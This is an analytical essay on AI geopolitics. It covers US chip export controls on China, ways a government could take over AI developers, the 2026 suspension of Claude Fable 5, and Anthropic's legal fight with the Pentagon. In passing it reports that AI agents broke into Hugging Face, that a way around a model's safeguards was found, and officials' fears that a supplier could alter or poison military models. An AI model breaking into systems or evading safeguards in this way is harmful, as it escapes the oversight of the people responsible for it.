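The controls have done less to hold back China's best models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, and the two performed about equally well. Egan also reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in 16 months, or in eight if its own stock of chips also doubled every eight months, both much longer than DeepSeek took.

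DeepSeek may have had help from OpenAI's work. Many people believe that it trained R1 partly on o1's outputs, a method known as distillation, or picked up ideas from OpenAI's staff at parties. Following another company also takes fewer resources than going first. So a short lag does not prove that the controls failed, and the comparison with o1 is now almost two years old. The lag between the best models is also weak evidence of how many copies or experiments each country can run. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

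Smuggling has weakened the controls. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers bring computers containing restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold to customers it expected to divert the chips. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. The central estimate is enough chips to fill almost 70 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek reported using for V3, so smuggling could matter a great deal to individual developers.

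American licensing has also had problems. A *New York Times* investigation, recounted by Cybernews, found that New Matrix, an approved H200 buyer, had listed an empty building as its address. The company's owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

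China's output of AI chips is also uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the controls, and some outside estimates were much higher. If he was right, the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 outnumbered Huawei's entire 2025 output by three to one.

Beijing's decision to keep those chips out supports the view that China's leaders see AI as a long industrial competition, since a government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would probably have let them in. But Beijing may also have distrusted the chips or wanted a better bargain. Whatever the reason, China's shortage of compute in 2026 was partly its own choice.

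### Whether denial slows a rival or hardens its resolve

Critics predicted in 2022 that the controls would help Chinese chipmakers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* sets out their reasoning. Chinese AI chips were worse than Nvidia's and attracted few customers, so their makers could not earn enough to improve them. The controls would break this cycle by sending Nvidia's Chinese revenue to its Chinese competitors.

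Huang made much the same argument to Congress in December 2026, warning that the restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Amodei disagrees and says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both have a commercial interest, since Huang's company sells chips and Amodei's competes with Chinese developers.

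They could both be right about different periods. Suppose that with open trade China's stock of compute would double every year. Controls immediately reduce the stock, but extra investment in domestic chips makes it grow faster from then on. The table shows how long China would take to catch up to the compute it would have had with open trade.

| Stock just after controls, as a share of stock with open trade | If it then grows 2.2-fold a year | If it then grows 2.5-fold a year |
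|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 years | 1 year |
| 60% | 5.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 40% | 9.6 years | 4.1 years |

The controls help the United States if AI becomes decisive before China's stock of chips catches up with what it would have been under open trade, and hurt it if AI becomes decisive later. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years should therefore favour denial more than someone who expects it in fifteen. China's stock would never catch up if it grew no faster under the controls than under open trade. The limits on chipmaking equipment are therefore crucial, because a protected market gives Huawei customers but not the machines it needs to supply them.

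Some of China's determination to build its own chip industry predates the controls. Beijing set up a state fund for the industry in 2014, and Egan puts China's investment through it at close to $100 billion. American sanctions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei later gave Beijing further reason to want independence. The October 2022 rules probably strengthened an existing policy, and nobody can say how much slower it would have gone without them.

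The H200 episode was a partial test of Huang's remedy. When Washington offered better chips, China largely refused delivery, as Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, observed in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Renewed sales therefore seem unlikely to make China dependent on Nvidia again. Huang's supporters could reply that Beijing would have been less wary if Washington had never cut it off. Even if so, that is more an argument against the 2022 export controls than a reason to expect much from selling chips now.

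Denying a rival chips could also make it more willing to fight. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain its expansion in Asia, and Japan's leaders chose to attack while they still had fuel. China needs foreign chips less urgently than Japan needed oil, because it makes some of its own and can run its economy and armed forces without the best ones. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would be decisive, they would see the controls as an effort to make their country permanently weaker and would have a stronger motive for sabotage.

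Bills in Congress would make the controls harder to lift. One would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales, and another would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking machines, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Permanent controls would protect the American lead from a president who wanted a quick trade deal. They would also leave American negotiators with less to offer China in return for limits on its own AI projects.

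## Government takeover of private AI development

A government that fears a foreign AI project can only withhold things from it or attack it. If the project belongs to a domestic company, the government can also take it over, which removes the threat to its own authority and keeps the technology. Paul Christiano predicted this kind of confiscation in 2014 for an economically dominant firm.

No government is known to have taken over a leading AI developer. The closest American case came in June 2026, when an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for 18 days. Officials said they were worried about hackers misusing the models, so the case is weak evidence of how a government would treat a company that seemed to be seeking dominance.

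### Why a state would absorb a company

A company close to superintelligence could threaten its own government. It might have better cyberweapons than the armed forces, or become so important to the economy that officials were afraid to enforce the law against it. But it would also be the country's best protection against a foreign project. If the government closed the company, its rivals would carry on.

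Suppose an AI company gives its country an advantage over rivals worth 100. Government control of the company's most important decisions would reduce this advantage to 95 and remove three-quarters of the threat the company poses to the government's authority. Full government ownership would remove the whole threat but reduce the advantage to 70, because engineers would leave and work would slow down.

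| What the government does | Result if the threat is 40 | Result if the threat is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the company alone | 60 | −100 |
| Controls its main decisions | 85 | 45 |
| Owns it | 70 | 70 |
| Closes it | 0 | 0 |

With these invented values, ownership is the best choice only when the threat exceeds 100. Below that, the government does better with partial control. The example leaves out how foreign governments would react, which could make ownership much less attractive.

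### Forms of control

| Form, roughly from weak to strong | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Access to models on agreed terms | Military and intelligence purchases |
| Security rules | Reports on training, vetted staff, better-protected models | The American reporting rules of 2023 |
| Control over release | Power to delay or withdraw a model | The suspension of Claude Fable 5 |
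| Equity stake | A share of profits, and sometimes votes or a board seat | Intel, 2025 |
| Compelled priorities | Its orders filled before those of other customers | The Defense Production Act |
| Full ownership | The choice of managers and of what to build | American nuclear production after 1946 |

The order is only approximate, because owning part of a company doesn't always mean controlling it. In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The stake gave the government less formal power over Intel than the Commerce Department had over Anthropic in June 2026, when the government owned none of Anthropic. But Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign two weeks before the deal, so the government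 probably had informal influence over Intel beyond its voting rights.

In June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. A stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits, and it would also give the government a financial reason to regulate those companies leniently.

### Aschenbrenner's project and soft nationalisation

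Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, partly because start-ups could not keep their secrets from China. He expected the few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location and work under government direction.

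In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) argue that the government is more likely to increase its control step by step, using whatever measures its security concerns seem to require. They call this soft nationalisation and list thirteen groups of measures covering management, development and use of models, security, and ownership. Officials might limit who can buy a model, restrict where its developers can work, classify research or decide who gets computing power.

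They give several reasons to doubt a complete takeover. American politicians generally believe that private competition produces better technology. Google, Microsoft and Meta have also built their AI laboratories into the rest of their businesses, so removing them would damage some of the world's largest companies and provoke strong legal and political resistance. Nvidia alone was worth $3 trillion when they wrote.

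One reader replied that these obstacles would matter much less to a government seriously frightened of superintelligence, which is the main point in dispute. Officials who became alarmed over several years could try milder measures first and stop once those worked, but if the alarm came suddenly, they might go straight to a takeover and deal with the lawsuits afterwards. Cheng and Katzke concede that a complete takeover is possible, but expect the political debate to take longer than a couple of months to reach that point.

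The two predictions are closer than they seem, because Aschenbrenner allowed that companies might stay private and join the government project he predicted through defence contracts or a joint venture. He could therefore be right that the government will direct AI development, even if no company's ownership changes.

An article in the Cairo Review predicts that American control will grow in stages. The government would first seek information about training and models, then require permission for some releases, then bring the companies into classified work. It would seriously consider ownership only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. The article lists four events that could speed this up: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learned about too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. In the last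 case, a government would take over its own companies in response to a foreign bid for dominance.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who warned of cheap attacks on data centres, say a national superintelligence project would need hardened sites, fewer Chinese components and stricter vetting of staff. They also worry that whoever commands the superintelligence might escape the usual constitutional limits. Taking over a company that had become too powerful for the government to control could therefore make the president too powerful for Congress and the courts to restrain.

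### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of the act's powers periodically. The act lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and use loans and purchases to increase production. Past presidents have mostly used the act to influence the supply of physical goods, such as medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

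In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points out that AI companies now own so much land, power equipment and computing hardware that they increasingly resemble heavy industry. The president could probably make a cloud company serve a military project before its commercial customers, or send Nvidia's next chips to a chosen laboratory. This would let the government concentrate much of the compute that a national project would need.

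The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in 2026, but it is unclear whether the act could force a company to train a model it does not want to make. The regulations let suppliers refuse orders for things they do not normally supply, and a developer could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product. The company might also claim that compelled training violates its freedom of speech.

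The act also lets the government collect information. According to The Cairo Review, President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The act does not allow the president to take ownership of a company. The original version included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953.

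### Emergency powers and the steel seizure

Presidents have further powers in an emergency, but none applies well to an AI company. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The act does not cover purely domestic property, and it exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

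Under the conscription law, if a company refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, the president can take over its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. The government could try to apply this power to a data centre, but a model with millions of civilian users is hard to describe as exclusively military.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) limits what a president can do without such a law. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for the Korean War. He relied on his general constitutional powers. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, and the government returned the mills. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour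 disputes. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's approval and weakest when acting against its wishes.

*Youngstown* would make it difficult for a president to seize OpenAI by decree, but it would not stop Congress from authorising a seizure. In that case, the government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before it lost. During an intelligence recursion, that might be long enough for the government to copy the models and move the work elsewhere, which a court could not easily reverse.

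Even if a law authorized a takeover, the Constitution would require the government to pay just compensation for taking private property for public use. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in 2026, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. That is roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. Partial control would be far cheaper, which is another reason to expect it.

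### The Atomic Energy Act as a precedent

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest American precedent for a state monopoly over a powerful technology. It transferred the wartime bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, made the government the owner of all fissile material and of nearly all the plants that produced it, and banned private patents on nuclear weapons. It also automatically made a broad range of nuclear information secret, even if a private scientist had discovered it without government help.

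The Atomic Energy Commission still relied on outside contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own nuclear reactors under licence to encourage them to develop civilian nuclear power. A government AI monopoly could also use contractors, leaving current staff in place under government direction.

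But the US government already owned the bomb programme in 1946, so it did not have to expropriate an industry or cut off its customers. Fissile material was also easier to monopolise than AI models, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Researchers published many of the methods of modern AI before governments took much interest, and China has capable models that an American secrecy law could not restrict.

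The act also damaged relations with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb, by stopping the United States from sharing most nuclear information with it. The British government decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. If the United States had a monopoly over superintelligence, friendly governments could likewise decide that they needed their own projects.

### From the Genesis Mission to the June 2026 order

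In November 2025, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform and use it to train AI models for research. The mission gives the government more AI capacity of its own, but its stated purpose is scientific discovery. Companies take part through agreements, and the mission does not take over any company or put the leading developers under federal direction.

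A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary arrangement under which companies can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. The order states that the arrangement does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models outside this arrangement.

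### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a public version of its Mythos 5 model, with safeguards to limit help with hacking and biology. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

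According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an American official confirmed the order, which was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

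The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said the technique made Fable usable as a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence when it acted, so outsiders could not judge the danger.

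Commerce used a private notice called an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public process. The department had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The law may not have supported the order. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, while the model stays on the company's servers, and the government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call providing those answers a release of the technology. The government could reply that a rival with enough of the answers can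 use them to train its own model. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible, at least for the model itself and perhaps for dangerous outputs, but doubts that it clearly covers every remote use. He notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export law to foreign remote access to controlled technology, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

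The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government eased the restrictions on Mythos three days later and lifted the rest on 30 June, before the court could rule. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland report. OpenAI meanwhile complied with a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, but told reporters that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Gold.

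The government thus gained influence over two leading companies' future releases without buying shares or passing a law. Anthropic had reasonable legal arguments against the export order, but it obeyed at once. A lawsuit would have taken months, and defying the order in the meantime would have risked prosecution. The episode suggests that a government can stop a company from selling a model much more easily than it can take over the company. It did not show whether the government could stop training, since Anthropic could have kept improving its models with American staff throughout.

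### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two congressmen, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn went further by mentioning "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence, though The Cairo Review interprets this as early contingency planning.

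The administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump in which they promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but no court can enforce it. Under the accord, the companies still make the decisions about training and release.

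On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is a committee, although Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, an armed service. Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Its duties include consulting consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

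Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and benefits and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its report is therefore due around the start of February 2027. The force's charter calls for stronger federal responses to AI incidents under existing legal powers, so the force does not seem to be preparing a takeover law. The charter also warns against overregulation, and Jay Clayton, who heads the force, has rejected a pause in development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

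A foreign government might be more interested in Clayton's reasons. He said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with dangers from its adversaries. When an intelligence chief coordinates AI policy to win a race, private American companies look more like parts of a national project, even if the government owns none of them.

### How China controls its AI companies

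China has shown that a state can curb a powerful company without owning it. Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the Alipay payment service and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they summoned him, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, which would have been a world record at the time.

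In 2021 regulators ordered Ant to become a financial holding company under central bank supervision and fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. Beijing had ordinary regulatory reasons to act, because Ant arranged enormous amounts of credit while banks carried most of the risk. But because of the timing, many observers concluded that Beijing was also responding to Ma's challenge to official authority.

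Beijing left Alibaba and Ant in business and later sought their help. Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, along with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. By then Alibaba was one of China's leading AI developers. The government had reduced Ma's independence without losing his companies' engineers, which is close to the outcome a state would want when dealing with an AI company that had become too powerful. However, Ant was a lender and could not have used its technology to resist the state.

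The Cairo Review describes China's current approach as "state steering". Companies must register public AI models with regulators and pass security reviews. The state also influences companies through access to compute, government contracts and informal instructions, and it holds small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. It also limits imports of Nvidia chips and foreign travel by researchers. Because Beijing can influence companies in these ways, it has little need to buy them.

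China's leaders also have reasons to avoid owning AI laboratories outright. The best laboratories need ambitious young engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, all of which they might lose if a ministry ran them. This resembles the American argument against nationalisation, but Beijing can move much faster from guiding laboratories to commanding them because no independent court would stop it.

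### The case for and against takeover

Supporters of a takeover can argue that nobody elected the people who run AI companies. If a technology might determine who wins a war or end human control, a government has a better claim to direct it than a firm's investors do. State control could also protect models from theft and end the race among domestic companies, which gives each a reason to neglect safety. Without that race, a government with a comfortable lead over foreign rivals could slow development without falling behind.

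Partial control could achieve some of this. Anthropic objected to how the Commerce Department blocked its model, but says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. A law with clear tests and a right of appeal would be less open to favouritism than private letters, and would also bind a company with better lawyers.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes all these forms of control, including equity stakes and profit-sharing. It says they all assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets, and argues that past state control of communications and computing technology shows the danger to competition. This is a good reason to doubt that a state project would invent useful products as quickly as private companies. It is a less convincing argument against state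 control of superintelligence development, because someone who thinks the companies are moving too fast may want the slowdown.

Concentrated power is a more serious objection. Competing companies can expose one another's mistakes, and their staff can resign or speak to journalists. A secret government project would have fewer critics, and a president who controlled it might use it against domestic opponents. Congress could require joint control by several branches of government, but it would have to do so before the project became powerful enough to ignore Congress.

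### How rivals would read it

A takeover could also look like the start of a national bid for dominance. In the earlier example, the leading company has 20 of a country's 100 units of compute and uses 12.6 of them for research. If the government gave that company 90 units and devoted them all to research, its research capacity would increase about sevenfold without any new chips. At the earlier growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the company would need more than two years to gain that much. Such a sudden shift in power would tempt a rival to take preventive action.

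A rival state would have little reason to believe that the government had acted only for safety. A takeover intended to slow research would look much the same from outside as one intended to speed it up, since both would bring guards, secrecy and fewer publications. Inspectors could tell the difference, but a government that had just nationalised its AI industry to protect it from spies would hesitate to let them in.

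This objection is weaker if rivals already regard the companies as instruments of the state. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats AI purely as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will read every tie between American laboratories and their government as evidence of containment. In June 2026, the NSA was reportedly already using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Chinese leaders who believe such reports may not see formal government ownership as much of a change.

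Allies can react badly to partial control too. British customers lost access to Fable 5 along with American ones, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Customers who fear another US government order may also turn to open Chinese models, which Washington cannot switch off.

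Government control could nevertheless make an international agreement easier. The United States cannot promise China that it will limit training unless it can make its own companies comply, and neither the September accord nor the Fable order gave it that power. A law that let the government monitor and halt large training runs would help it keep such a promise. If the government also accepted foreign inspection, China would have some evidence that the new powers were meant to restrain the companies.

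## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department restricted its best models that June. The dispute is the best evidence so far of how the American government treats an AI developer that defies it, and how far courts will protect the developer. However, the dispute was about terms of use, and the Pentagon did not accuse Anthropic of seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

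### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce them. With the limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

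That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

Dario Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans well enough. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

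Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

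On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

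That last order was potentially the most damaging. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells cloud services to the military, so the order, read literally, would have forced Amazon to stop doing one or the other. Losing a major source of compute could hurt an AI developer far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the order.

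### Two statutes and two courts

A supply-chain designation lets the government exclude a company's products from certain purchases, including when other contractors build them into what they sell. It does not close the company or stop it from selling to the public. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure against tampering with military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
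| Who may impose it | The defence secretary | Executive agencies, including the Pentagon |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Position in November 2026 | Anthropic won | The government won, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 act allows a company to petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice. Challenges under the older law go through the ordinary courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. This favoured the Pentagon, which could keep Claude out of defence contracts by winning either one.

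### What each side argued

The government's main argument was that a supplier must not dictate military policy. Hegseth held that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", decide what the armed forces do. On this argument, the armed forces must obey the law, but a private company should not be able to add its own limits. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had claimed a role in approving operations. He later said that its leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits, though a commander under attack could hardly wait for such a call.

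Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation it disapproved of. He pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the military operation.

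Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for criticising official policy. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, but denied that refusing a contract term made it a saboteur.

The government's principle is strong. Few people would want an arms manufacturer to decide which lawful missions its customers may carry out, and Anthropic's limits were partly political. Amodei said that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values, and a government could fairly claim that Congress should make that judgement. But the principle mainly justifies buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy. It does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for work unrelated to the military.

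### The March injunction and the April refusal

Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with official policy. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her ruling.

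The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In the passage MeriTalk quotes, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The United States was then at war with Iran.

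The financial harm may have looked contained partly because Lin had already suspended the much broader bans. Even so, the decision suggests that a developer challenging its government during a conflict should expect less help from the courts, at least at first. A government responding to a foreign bid for AI dominance would almost certainly claim similar urgency.

### The judgment of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk, and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of arrogance. The same usage limits had applied for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording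 a concern about supply-chain risk.

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. But its lawyers also said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger, so the refusal alone could not explain the punishment.

Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that this more lenient standard did not apply, because telling private companies whom they may deal with goes far beyond a customer's decision. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that standard.

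She also found that the government should have shown Anthropic its reasons and let the company answer before acting. This mattered because Michael's main claim was wrong. Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government abandoned that claim during the case and argued instead that a future version might be poisoned, which could happen with any AI supplier.

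Lin ruled that Section 3252 targets covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no such discussion. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

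The threat to use the Defense Production Act further weakened the government's case. Lin pointed out that invoking the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, days before Hegseth called the company a threat. An official who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software would have little reason to force it to supply more. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, though, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

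Other Pentagon conduct supported the same conclusion. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

Anthropic lost one important argument. It cited the principle behind the 1952 steel-seizure case to argue that Trump had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had not shown he clearly lacked that power. A president who gave a similar order without punishing anyone's speech might therefore succeed.

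Lin decided that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction, but left the terms to a separate order. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction by a week. MeriTalk nonetheless reported that she had "permanently blocked" the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* later described the permanent injunction as granted.

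### The September ruling

In September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. Lin had ruled only on the Section 3252 designation, and the one under Section 4713 was still in force, so the announcement did not openly defy her.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", so the government need not show hostile intent. Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the military was able to do with it, even if the company could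 not change the model afterwards.

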